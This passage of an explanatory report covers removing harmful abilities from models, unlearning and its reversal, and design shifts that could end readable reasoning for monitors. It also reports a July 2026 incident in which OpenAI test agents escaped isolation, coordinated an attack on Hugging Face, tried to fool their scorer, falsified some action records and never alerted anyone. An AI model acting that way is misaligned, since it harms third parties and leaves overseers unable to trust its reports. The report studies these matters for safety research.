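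Their main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They scored each weight by how much it contributed to harmful answers, excluded the weights that mattered most for ordinary tasks, and set the highest-scoring of the rest to zero. This removed about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights. For the smallest model, 0.001% would be about 80,000 of its 8 billion weights. Removing the same number of random weights of similar size had almost no effect.

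| Ability | Llama 8B, before | Llama 8B, after | Qwen 14B, before | Qwen 14B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing harmful text (0 to 1) | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 85% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Explaining the harm (1 to 5) | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Calling harmful requests harmful | 99% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Calling harmless requests harmless | 98% | 68% | 100% | 88% |
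| Trivia questions | 68% | 64% | 69% | 65% |

For every row except refusals and trivia, the researchers kept the models from refusing to answer, because a refusal would have hidden whether the model still had the ability.

Harmful writing almost disappeared, while the other abilities mostly survived. Orgad and colleagues describe those abilities as largely preserved, which slightly overstates the result. After the removal, Llama classified almost a third of harmless requests as harmful, and scores for Qwen's explanations fell by more than a quarter of the scale. Llama also refused 70% of harmless questions about financial advice, up from 2%. Ordinary benchmarks might not detect this side effect.

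Ordinary abilities were also spared partly by design, because the method excludes weights that matter for ordinary tasks. The result is still informative because harmful writing could fall so far under that restriction. The same method couldn't isolate factual knowledge. When the researchers removed weights that supported trivia answers, harmful writing declined at roughly the same rate as trivia performance, so the method doesn't make every ability look separable.

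Removing the weights that supported refusal had the reverse effect. Llama's refusal rate fell from 85% to 6%, and its harmful writing increased. Orgad and colleagues describe this as a double dissociation between writing harmful text and refusing to. But a model that refuses less will write more harmful text almost automatically, so these results are weaker evidence than they appear. Better evidence comes from the three main models after they could no longer refuse. Removing their harmful-writing weights still lowered their harmfulness scores by 82% to 95%, and lowered their trivia scores by at most 5 points.

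Refusal was less separable from explaining and detecting harm. Removing it lowered Llama's explanation score from 4.6 to 3.0 and made its detection less reliable. Yet the sets of weights behind any two of the four abilities shared less than 3.3% of their combined weights. Removing one ability can therefore impair another that uses mostly different weights, perhaps because one uses the results of the other.

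After a small amount of fine-tuning on harmful examples, the model largely resumed writing harmful text, though some of its answers had the form of harmful instructions without any usable detail. The removal had mostly disrupted the production of harmful text and left the underlying knowledge in place. If a capability is what a model can do under good conditions, much of this one was never removed.

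### Separability that appears during training

The harmful-writing weights were easier to separate in some models than in others. In the version of Llama-3.1-8B that had only been pretrained, Orgad and colleagues could reduce harmful writing by 47.5% before trivia accuracy fell by more than 5 points. In the version with safety training, they could reduce it by 92.2%.

They also followed one model, OLMo-3-7B, through the stages of its training. They tested versions that could no longer refuse, so that refusals alone couldn't explain the results, and allowed a loss of up to 10 points on trivia. Removal reduced harmful writing by 38.5% after supervised fine-tuning and by 94.1% after the next stage, which trained the model to prefer some answers to others. The network design didn't change, so training alone made the ability more separable. The researchers didn't control the training, so it isn't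 clear whether the safety content of that stage was responsible or just more training.

Separability also depended on model size. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the researchers could not separate harmful writing from general ability at 1.5 billion parameters, could separate it at 7 billion only with significant damage to general ability, and separated it best at 14 and 32 billion. They could remove the ability to detect harm from the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model while leaving most other abilities intact, but in Llama it declined together with trivia accuracy and coherent writing. A lesion map of one transformer is thus a poor guide to another, and there is even less reason to expect the same map in a new network design.

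### Does unlearned knowledge come back?

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove knowledge from a trained model by training it further. In 2024, Nathaniel Li and colleagues introduced WMDP, the 3,668-question benchmark that supplied the biology questions for the filtering experiment, and an unlearning method called RMU. RMU trains the model so that hazardous text produces internal activity pointing in a random direction, while other text produces much the same activity as before.

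Researchers usually check the side effects of unlearning with MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The simplest unlearning method, gradient ascent, trains the model to predict hazardous text badly. *Module-Aware Parameter-Efficient Machine Unlearning on Transformers* (2025) applied it to Zephyr-7B, a small open model. Accuracy on hazardous biology questions fell from 64.7% to 26.8%, close to guessing, but MMLU accuracy also fell, from 58.5% to 40.8%. A small part of the MMLU drop may be unavoidable because the test includes some biology. Other methods lower MMLU scores less, but a low score on the hazardous questions after unlearning doesn't mean the knowledge is gone.

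According to *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025), earlier studies show that common safety training hides dangerous knowledge instead of removing it, and that even specialised unlearning is easy to reverse. Test results from 2026 mostly support this. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known methods on the biology questions, and none prevented relearning. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), brief retraining raised Zephyr's accuracy from 26% to 51% after unlearning with one standard method. The paper reports that its own method kept accuracy at 26% under the same retraining, but new defences often look strong until other researchers test them.

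A model whose score rises after training on hazardous biology may have recovered old knowledge or learned the material from scratch. Researchers can tell which by comparing it with a model that never had the knowledge. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Beyond Data Filtering*, using small models trained on Wikipedia. After unlearning with RMU, a model needed only 50 steps of retraining to predict biology articles as well as a normal model. Models trained without the biology articles needed 325 to 350 steps, so the unlearned model had probably kept much of its biology knowledge.

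Knowledge can also return after training that wasn't meant to restore it. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) used RMU to lower Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's score on the biology questions from 83.2% to 44.1%. Fine-tuning of the kind developers routinely do then raised it to 78.3%. They also note that fine-tuning can restore unlearned knowledge even when the new data is unrelated to the hazardous subject, much as Wikipedia text undid a safeguard in the filtering experiment. The knowledge must therefore have remained in the model after RMU.

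Unlearning may only suppress a model's knowledge, as training it to refuse does, so a developer who tests the model only by asking it questions could underestimate what it can do.

### Training a capability into a removable part

Finding an ability in a finished network is difficult, so some researchers decide in advance where the network will store it. In normal training, every example can adjust every parameter. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method of the same name that blocks some of these adjustments. For example, a developer might let text about viruses adjust only one small region of the network, then delete that region after training.

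The developer doesn't have to label every relevant text. In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to a single dimension of a model's internal activity, but that dimension also became linked to "Oregon", "Sacramento" and other related words. They call this effect absorption. Once a region has learned something useful about a topic, the model uses that region on related text too, so training puts less pressure on other regions to learn the same thing.

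They then tried to remove virology from a model with 700 million parameters by routing 20 related words. At first, deleting the region hurt the model's performance on general text even more than on hazardous biology. They repaired the model with a little training on general text, then retrained it briefly on biology to check that the knowledge didn't return at once. Its perplexity was then about 20% higher than the original model's on hazardous biology and 3% higher on general text, so the method weakened the model's virology but was far from removing it completely.

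In a smaller test on children's stories, gradient routing removed a topic better than data filtering when some of the relevant stories were unlabelled, but it also made the model worse at other stories. When every story was labelled, filtering was the most robust method. Cloud and colleagues also point out that much of the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon is ordinary biology, so any method of removing a capability may inevitably harm others that depend on the same knowledge.

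Shilov and colleagues at Anthropic and in its fellows programme developed a less disruptive version called selective gradient masking. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia. In each block of layers, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 other units for biology. Training on articles labelled as biology adjusted only the reserved parts. For a tenth of the remaining articles, they switched the reserved parts off so that the model learned to work without them. Training on most other articles adjusted the whole network as usual.

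Deleting the reserved parts left the model worse at predicting biology articles than models trained on filtered data. It took 350 steps to relearn biology, as many as the most strictly filtered model. Its general performance fell about as much as it would have with 5% less computing power for training. The model kept some knowledge of medicine and chemistry that strict filtering had removed.

Absorption seemed to work better in larger networks. In a separate experiment that removed Spanish from a bilingual model, the researchers left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. The remaining network learned only about as much Spanish from them as an ordinary model would from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% as many. This leakage shrank as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. But these models are tiny and too weak for WMDP, so the researchers measured only how well they predict text, which can't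 show that a dangerous ability has gone.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to models with up to 5 billion parameters. They gave each restricted subject, such as virology, cybersecurity or nuclear physics, its own small module, so a developer could switch each subject on or off separately after a single training run. In larger models, the loss on removed subjects was larger while the loss on retained subjects stayed small, much as with data filtering.

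The measurements also show that a model can learn a lot about a topic without studying it directly. In a test on children's stories, the researchers removed the module for stories about deadlines. The model still predicted those stories as well as an ordinary model did after 61% of its training. A model that had never seen such stories did about the same, matching the ordinary model at 65% of its training. Much of the knowledge needed to predict a story about a deadline is general knowledge of stories, which a module for deadlines would not contain.

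All of these methods require training from scratch, but Jin and colleagues propose a method that works on finished mixture-of-experts models. It copies the experts that hazardous text uses much more often than general text does, then continues training. During this training, hazardous text adjusts only the copies, and general text trains the original experts with the copies left out. Deleting the copies lowered Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's biology score by 48.4 points and changed its MMLU score by less than 3 points. After a light round of RMU to remove the remaining hazardous knowledge, the biology score was 32.4%. The ordinary fine-tuning that had brought the RMU model back to 78.3% raised this model's score only to 42.8%.

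Jin and colleagues ran this comparison themselves, and a determined attacker might do more than ordinary fine-tuning. Still, the comparison is good evidence that changing a network's structure can make two abilities easier to separate. The method depends on that structure, because a dense network has no experts to copy or delete. A developer who switched to a different design would need another way to confine the knowledge and would have to test again whether it stayed out.

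## Design changes that could join functions now kept apart

Some functions are easy to separate because different parts of a system perform them. A developer can disconnect a search tool or erase saved notes without changing the model. If the next model learns to do these jobs itself, the developer would have to find a function among billions of parameters to remove it, and a little retraining may bring it back.

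Developers have several times moved functions from separate components into models. *AI System-to-Model Innovation* (Schiestle and Imbrie, 2025), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the pattern. It begins with a compound system, which combines at least one model with components that handle data in ways the model hasn't learned. Once a function proves useful in such a system, researchers may train a model to perform it without the extra components.

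### How a function moves into a model

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had two neural networks. One proposed moves and the other estimated who was winning, and a search procedure used both to look ahead. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, had a single network that did both jobs. According to Schiestle and Imbrie, AlphaGo Zero surpassed AlphaGo after 72 hours of training, won all 100 games against it, and ran on 4 specialised chips instead of 48.

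AlphaGo Zero merged AlphaGo's separate networks for choosing moves and judging positions, but it also learned without records of human games and used a better network design, so the merger can't explain the whole improvement. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) measured the effect of the merger alone. It made the program slightly worse at predicting experts' moves and better at judging positions. Playing strength rose by about 600 Elo points, enough to win roughly 97% of games against the version with separate networks. But separate networks had already been good enough to beat a champion, and search stayed outside the network in both programs.

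The move to reasoning models changed the training procedure instead. Users had found that language models gave better answers when prompted to work step by step. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to train its o1 model to do this without being asked. This was partly a change in propensity, since earlier models could already reason in steps when prompted. But the training also improved the reasoning itself, and o1's scores kept rising as it spent longer on each problem.

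Safety measures can also move from outside a model into its weights. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety first steered running models by adding patterns of activity for concepts such as honesty. They later used the same idea in fine-tuning, to interrupt the internal activity that leads to harmful text.

Three pairs of functions that are now separate could be joined in one network: prediction and the control of action, learning and deployment, and reasoning and its written record. Joining two functions this way makes them harder to separate, but it doesn't necessarily make them depend on each other, since lesion experiments can sometimes remove one skill and leave another.

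### Prediction and the control of action

In brains, the circuits that predict are closely tied to the circuits that act. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) argues that prediction evolved because it helped animals control their behaviour. Fast loops in the spinal cord and brainstem keep posture and breathing steady, slower loops choose between actions, and the cortex adjusts these older loops without replacing them.

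Developers build agents from language models in the opposite order, first training the model to predict text and then surrounding it with software that turns its text into actions. In a typical loop, the software gives the model a goal and a list of tools. The model writes a request, such as a search query, and the software runs the search and adds the result to the model's input. The software also contains permissions, saved memory, and rules for retrying and stopping. The paper calls the boundary between model and software the "Cartesian cut," after Descartes' division of mind from body.

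Everything that passes between the model and the software around it has to be text or code. This makes an agent easy to log and restrict, but small changes in how the software formats its messages can change the agent's behaviour a lot. Poor software can also hide what a model can do. Suppose a model fails a hacking test only because the software cuts off long outputs from the command line. A one-line fix to the software could raise the score with no change to the model.

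Training a model on the results of its actions would weaken the separation between the model and the software that runs it as an agent. Suppose the software stops an agent after three failed attempts. If developers train the model on thousands of tasks and reward it for finishing them, it may learn when another attempt is worthwhile. The software can stay in place, but the model's parameters then largely determine how persistent the agent is.

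Developers have a strong reason to train agents to notice and fix their own mistakes, because errors build up over long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from mistakes will finish a 100-step task 37% of the time. If it learns to catch and fix half of its mistakes, it will finish 61% of the time.

This shift is already under way. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* cites several projects that use reinforcement learning on multi-step tool use, and suggests that leading companies may increasingly sell the model and its software as one product. There are also more fully integrated agents, including robot models that turn images and instructions directly into movements, but they need expensive interactive data and are much less widely used than agents that work through tools. The paper predicts that control will keep moving into models unless someone deliberately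 resists it. This forecast is based on design and incentives and is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure how much control has moved so far.

Some safety evidence would still hold after the change. Someone still has to connect an agent to an email account or a bank, so permissions can remain outside the model. But testers could no longer read the software's rules to learn when the agent will retry or give up, and would have to observe its behaviour in many situations. If performance depended less on the surrounding software, however, testers would be less likely to miss a dangerous ability because of a badly built test setup.

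### Learning and deployment

A language model normally stops learning when its developer releases it. It can use what someone tells it during a conversation, but its parameters don't change, so the next conversation starts with the same model. Developers have practical reasons to keep the parameters fixed. New training can overwrite old skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Storing different parameters for every user would be expensive, and hostile users could corrupt a model that learned from everyone.

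Continual learning would merge training and deployment by letting a model update its parameters as it works. Developers have mostly used substitutes, such as saving notes for the model to read later or collecting data from users for the next training run. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) came closer in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, though their model was still far from learning a job over several months as a person would. They taught a small model to write study notes on a passage and then fine-tune itself on the notes. Its accuracy on questions about the passage, which it could no longer see, rose from about 33% to 47%. However, as the model studied more passages, it got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones.

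Almost all testing before release assumes that the tested model is the one people will use, but a model with continual learning would keep changing after release. Unlearning would be especially unreliable, since ordinary fine-tuning can reverse it. Filtering the training data should last longer, but O'Brien and colleagues tested their filtered models with at most 305 million tokens of text about dangerous biology. If 10,000 researchers each worked through 30,000 tokens of such text a day, a model that learned from all of them would take in 300 million tokens every day, while one that learned from a single researcher would need 27 years to reach that total.

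If a model learned from each user privately, the updates would produce thousands of slightly different models. Each could have gained or lost different abilities, and nobody could test them all thoroughly. Combining every user's updates in one shared model would leave only that model to test, but it would also make what one user taught it available to everyone else.

### Reasoning and its written record

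A standard transformer can do only as many steps of computation per token as it has layers. To reason for longer, it has to generate text and read it back. This text separates each stage of a long argument from the next, and people can read it.

A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 can carry at most 17 bits of information, while a list of 4,096 internal numbers, at 16 bits each, takes up 65,536 bits. A model that passed these numbers directly to its next stage, instead of a token, could in principle carry forward much more, such as several unfinished lines of thought at once, but there would be no words for people to read.

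In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-2 to reason by feeding its last internal state back in as its next input instead of choosing a word. On a logic task that required planning ahead, it got 97% of the questions right, compared with about 78% for the same model using written reasoning. On school arithmetic it did worse, at 34% compared with 43%. Looped transformers and the diffusion system LaDiR also do more of their reasoning internally.

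The best-documented systems of this kind are much smaller than commercial models. One obstacle is that people have written down many examples of reasoning in words, but there are none for a model's internal states. Internal steps are also slower to train, because the model has to compute each one before it can start the next. If a leading developer solves these problems, outsiders may not find out quickly, since developers rarely publish their network designs and OpenAI already hid o1's full reasoning from users.

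Safety researchers read a model's written reasoning to find out whether it plans to cheat or has noticed that it is being tested. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argue that this practice is valuable but fragile, partly because new designs that let models reason internally could end it. Written reasoning is already imperfect evidence, because it doesn't always reflect the computation that produced the answer. It is probably most reliable for tasks too long for the model to do without writing, which are also the tasks where internal reasoning would save the most writing.

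### Scientist AI

A larger dispute is whether understanding can stay separate from agency as AI systems become more capable. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a system called Scientist AI that would explain the world without acting in it. Yoshua Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to build it.

In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues divide agency into affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence, each a matter of degree. Goal-directedness means preferring some outcomes to others and favouring behaviour that brings about the preferred ones. Intelligence means learning, remembering and reasoning well. They argue that a very intelligent system without affordances can't affect the world, and that one without goals has no reason to use its affordances in any particular direction. LawZero therefore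 wants to increase intelligence while limiting affordances and goal-directedness.

Fornasiere and colleagues point out that a language model trained only to predict human text has no goals as a predictor, but that developers can easily give it goals through instruction tuning, reinforcement learning or the software around it. This supports their claim that prediction can be separated from having goals, but it also suggests that someone who obtained a goal-free system could turn it into an agent without much work.

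*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design in more detail. Its core is a Predictor that estimates the probability that a given statement is true. The training data would distinguish facts from claims. If a company says that its drug works, the data would record only that the company said so, and the Predictor would have to infer from all the available evidence whether the drug works. This distinction is supposed to let the Predictor learn from human writing without imitating the writers' goals.

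The training must also be "consequence-invariant," meaning it never rewards the Predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers. With such rewards, it might learn to make its own forecasts come true. The Predictor trains on a fixed dataset and can learn from new observations only in a later training run. Scientist AI therefore depends on keeping learning separate from deployment. A version that learned continually from the effects of its answers would lose this protection.

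Separate code, which people can inspect, would take any actions the system needs. It would also use the Predictor to estimate how likely an answer is to cause harm, and compare this with the chance of the same harm if the system gave no answer. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether a procedure would make a deadly toxin, and the Predictor estimates a 30% chance that releasing its answer would cause harm. If the chance were 1% without an answer, answering would multiply the odds of harm by about 42, from 1/99 to 3/7. The system withholds the answer if the natural logarithm of this factor, here 3.75, is above a chosen limit.

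### What the safety proof assumes

The 2026 paper also gives an upper bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

*P*(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*

The researchers group all possible Predictors into bands by their distance from the training target. *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band, with each Predictor weighted by its probability at random initialisation. *C* is the largest factor by which training can increase the share within a band. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. These numbers are invented, because nobody has measured either quantity for a real system.

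The two terms correspond to two ways understanding and agency could be coupled. If most of the accurate Predictors were goal-directed and dangerous, the bands close to the target would contain a large share of dangerous ones, and *R* would be large. If dangerous Predictors were rare but training tended to find them anyway, *C* would be large. Bengio and colleagues argue that both are small, because causing serious harm would require many coordinated errors and nothing in the training rewards that coordination. The argument is reasonable, but it nearly assumes a point that critics dispute, that getting very good at prediction doesn't itself favour goal-directed computation.

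The bound also does not cover honest mistakes, misuse by people, or the safety of agents built on top of the Predictor. The paper lists requirements for converting text into facts and claims but gives no finished method.

LawZero hasn't reported results from a trained prototype of Scientist AI. The only experiments on its research list test whether existing Llama, Olmo and Qwen models can detect changes to their own internal activity. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia was donating computing power to train and evaluate core components of Scientist AI at scale. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that the two governments are funding the next phase with C$300 million. Scientist AI therefore has a detailed design and substantial funding, but there is no evidence yet of how capable it would be.

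### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler argued that AI could reach superhuman ability as a collection of services, each with a limited task, instead of as one agent with broad, lasting goals. One service might design a bridge, another might check the design, and a third might develop new services. Drexler also distinguished between the ability to do a task and the ability to learn, since a service can apply what a development process has learned without learning anything itself. He argued that people could get the full range of AI's abilities without building agents, but he didn't claim that nobody would build them.

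The history since 2019 supports this only in part. Companies sell AI for translation, coding and customer service as separate products, and people direct much of the work. But the same general model can run all of these products with different instructions and tools, so their capabilities are much less separable than these are. A translation service built on a model with knowledge of virology still contains that knowledge, even if no user asks about it.

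### Does acting improve understanding?

Gwern Branwen made the best-known case against such separations in the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He was responding to the idea that people could avoid the risks of agents by building "tool AIs" that only give information. He argued that agents will be more intelligent as well as more useful, because intelligence depends on making good choices. A learner does better if it can choose which data to study, which calculations to run and which experiments to try.

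Choosing which tests to run can greatly reduce the number needed. Suppose a scientist has 1,023 doses of a drug in increasing order and wants the lowest one that works. By testing the middle dose and then halving the remaining range each time, the scientist can find it in 10 tests. If someone else picks the doses at random, the scientist will need about 1,500 tests on average, including repeats, to cover both the lowest working dose and the one just below it.

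Critics of Scientist AI add that observation alone often can't reveal causes. Suppose half of 1,000 mice carry a certain gut bacterium, and 400 of the 500 carriers are ill, compared with 100 of the other 500. The bacterium might cause the illness, or the illness might allow the bacterium to grow. Both explanations fit the records exactly, and more records of the same kind wouldn't show which is right. But if researchers infected every mouse, 80% would be ill under the first explanation and 50%, the same as before, under the second.

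Scientist AI's Predictor could still learn from experiments that other people carried out, because Bengio and colleagues plan to include medical studies and replicated measurements in its training data. Records also show which event came first, and people write a great deal about causes. A system can therefore learn the result of infecting the mice without infecting them itself. But it loses the chance to choose the next experiment immediately, which could slow it down a lot in a new field where nobody has done the relevant studies.

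*TwinLab-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents that request experiments from simulations of real laboratories. On 33 tasks whose starting materials lacked the decisive data, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-flash each made one attempt per task with every request for an experiment refused, and neither passed any. With the usual number of experiments allowed, DeepSeek-flash passed 6, and at least one of the tested agents passed 28. The zero scores are unsurprising, given the missing data. They show that the models needed new information, but not that the model interpreting the results also had to choose the experiments.

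Scientist AI divides that work as well. One component proposes hypotheses and lines of reasoning, and the Predictor evaluates them. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that the first component needn't be trustworthy as long as the Predictor is neutral. A separate program could then identify the most informative experiment and suggest it to a person. This design is a good reply to the claim that discovery requires one unified agent, but a weaker reply to the claim that agents learn faster, because every handover takes time and loses some information.

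People can also cause problems by acting on the answers. A user who asks how to cure cancer might get a plan that includes building an agent, and then carry it out. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* warns that a system that can't act directly can still influence action through its advice, and that people may stop checking advice that is usually right. LawZero's guardrail is meant to withhold dangerous answers, but how well it works depends on the Predictor's estimates of harm, which nobody has tested yet.

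### The commercial case for agents

Gwern also argues that companies that let AI act directly will tend to beat those that don't, because a tool that waits for a person to approve each step is slow. Bengio, in *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, agrees that the commercial value of automating human tasks is helping to drive the growth in agents' abilities. Someone could therefore accept that understanding and agency can be separated and still expect most advanced systems to have both.

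Bengio proposes using non-agentic systems as monitors that reject dangerous inputs to, or outputs from, less trusted agents. Companies could buy a monitor as a safety component, so it wouldn't have to replace agents in the market. But it would have to understand the agents' actions well enough to recognise harmful ones, and quickly enough not to delay the agents' work. If agents learn much faster because they can act, the monitor could fall behind them. The plan therefore depends more on how much acting speeds up learning than on whether understanding without agency is possible at all.

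### Moving functions out of the model

Functions also move out of models. Schiestle and Imbrie describe how engineers built retrieval systems because language models can learn from their prompts. These systems search a database and add relevant documents to the prompt. Facts that the model would otherwise store in its parameters can then stay in the database, where a developer can correct or delete them without retraining. Some of the system's knowledge therefore depends on access to the database. Removing that access takes away only what the model didn't also learn in training, so it works best when the training data is also filtered.

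A design change can join two functions and leave others separate. OneGen uses a single model to find documents and write answers from them, which usually takes two models with separate representations of the question. But the documents stay in an external store, so a developer can still remove a subject by deleting its documents.

Developers have a similar choice with specialist modules. They can build a mixture-of-experts network, training the experts and the router together as a single model, or they can train several models separately and add a router that chooses between them. Schiestle and Imbrie count only the second arrangement as a compound system. The two could look much the same from outside, but removing a skill should be easier in the second because its models were not trained to depend on one another.

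Makers of self-driving cars also have to choose whether to train a separate network for each sensor and combine the results or train one network on all the sensors together. A single network can use what it learns from one sensor when processing data from the others, while separate networks make it easier to add or replace a sensor. According to Schiestle and Imbrie, training everything together may be more efficient, and compound systems may be easier to extend. So functions that are stable and in constant use will probably tend to move into models, while there is more reason to keep functions outside if they change often or need inspection, as company records and permissions do.

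### Required couplings and profitable ones

A design *requires* a coupling between two functions if no system of that design can have one without the other, however much its developer spends. Such requirements are often specific to one design. A standard transformer must write text to reason for more steps than its layers allow, so long reasoning produces text whether or not the developer wants it. A looped transformer doesn't have this requirement. A developer could still train it to write out its steps, but readable reasoning would then require deliberate training instead of being a by-product.

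Other couplings exist because they improve performance. DeepMind could have kept two networks in AlphaGo Zero and accepted a weaker player. Companies can keep an agent's stopping rules in separate software, though the agent will then finish fewer long tasks. A model can keep saved notes instead of updating its parameters, though it may then learn less from experience. In each case, a law or an agreement between developers could preserve the separation, but their likelihood of complying would depend on how much performance they lost. Developers might accept the 5% loss of training efficiency that came with confining a small model's knowledge of biology to removable parts, but far fewer would accept a system that learned a tenth as fast as its competitors.

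A system seems to need information from experiments to understand the world, but it doesn't seem to need to act in the world itself. If so, combining understanding with agency is mostly useful rather than necessary, and the strength of the coupling depends on how much slower and less capable a system becomes without agency. Nobody has measured this at scale. LawZero's planned training runs could provide a first estimate if researchers compare the resulting Predictor with an agent trained on similar data with the same computing power.

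## How uncertainty about coupling changes a risk estimate

Many of the worst harms from AI would need several abilities at once. Morris and colleagues point out that planning a biological attack or breaking into a network takes reasoning, coding and knowledge of the field. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) lists seven abilities that could contribute to loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. These abilities include deception, evading oversight, acting autonomously and self-replication. Experts don't agree on which combination would be enough.

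The probability of a harm that requires several abilities depends on how likely each ability is and on whether the abilities tend to arrive together. A forecaster could estimate the probability of each ability correctly and still be wrong about the probability of the harm by a factor of a hundred.

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that no current system could use these abilities in combination, in sequence, over long periods and in real-world settings. Agents at the time consistently failed on longer tasks and often couldn't adapt to unexpected obstacles. An incident five months later gives reason to reconsider that judgement.

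### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from the nonprofit METR, is a detailed outside account of the incident. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI to prepare it.

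OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. METR concludes that together they reached milestones they couldn't have reached alone. The agents also researched ways to falsify the records of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small falsifications.

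The agents therefore combined hacking, planning, coordination and attempts to avoid detection over several days against a real company. In February, Bengio and colleagues had considered much of this beyond the ability of AI models, so their judgement is a poor guide to the models of July.

The attack wasn't loss of control in their sense, because it wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. But human oversight doesn't seem to be why it wound down. According to the timeline in The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*, OpenAI employees found clues in their logs only on 18 and 19 July. OpenAI says in its technical report that it had disabled certain safeguards to measure the models' full abilities in the test, and that the guardrails in its products would have flagged the attack as unsafe.

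The incident is only weak evidence that these abilities come together on their own. Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* reports that an unreleased model carried out most of the hack, and that OpenAI had trained it to be more persistent than many other models and to work more collaboratively with other agents, so the combination was partly OpenAI's choice. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* quotes the company as calling its models "powerful, persistent, and collaborative enough" to exploit weaknesses across several computer systems. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that the agents often recognised that hacking real companies had nothing to do with their assignment, but most carried on and none alerted OpenAI. This behaviour, like persistence and collaboration,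 is at least partly a matter of propensity, which a test of hacking skill alone would have missed.

The number of agents also affects the estimate. Suppose each agent has a 1% chance of succeeding at one step of an attack, and an agent that succeeds can share the result with the others. If 700 agents try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.9%. If they are so alike that they all succeed or fail together, the chance stays at 1%. For agents that run the same model, it would be somewhere in between, and testing a single agent once can't show where.

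Outsiders have limited knowledge of the incident. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI dictated the terms of METR's investigation and limited its scope to one week. METR also had to rely on AI agents for much of the reading, and it describes them as often unreliable.

### Multiplying probabilities

Suppose a harm needs three capabilities, and a forecaster gives each one a 10% chance of reaching a dangerous level in some future system. (All inputs in this calculation are made up.) If the capabilities are independent, the chance that all three reach that level is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If either all three reach it or none does, the chance is 10%.

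The forecasts for single capabilities only determine a range. The chance of having all the capabilities can't be higher than the chance of having the least likely one, which gives the upper limit. For the lower limit, the chance that at least one capability falls short can't be higher than the sum of their separate chances of falling short. For *n* capabilities with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, this means:

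max(0, *p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ − (*n* − 1)) ≤ *P*(all) ≤ min(*p*₁, …, *p*ₙ)

If three capabilities each have a 10% probability, the probability of all three occurring together can be anywhere from 0 to 10%, and independence gives 0.1%. If their probabilities are 90%, 90% and 80%, the range is 60% to 80%, and independence gives 64.8%. Coupling can therefore change the estimate by the largest factor when each capability is unlikely on its own, which is also when people are most tempted to multiply the probabilities and dismiss the risk.

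A forecaster usually won't know whether the capabilities are coupled. Suppose the risk is 0.1% if they are independent and 10% if they are fully coupled, and the forecaster is 90% confident in independence and gives full coupling a 10% chance. The estimate is then 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 10%, or about 1.1%, which is eleven times the estimate under independence. More than nine tenths of it comes from full coupling, even though the forecaster considers that unlikely. Even a 1% chance of full coupling doubles the estimate from 0.1% to about 0.2%. Calculating from the most likely assumption alone can therefore give a badly wrong answer.

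Partial coupling falls between these extremes. Suppose the forecaster's uncertainty about each capability follows a bell curve, and the top 10% of the curve counts as dangerous. The results then depend on the correlation between each pair of capabilities.

| Correlation | All three dangerous | At least one dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| 0.3 | 0.7% | 24.2% |
| 0.68 | 2.8% | 19.3% |
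| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% |

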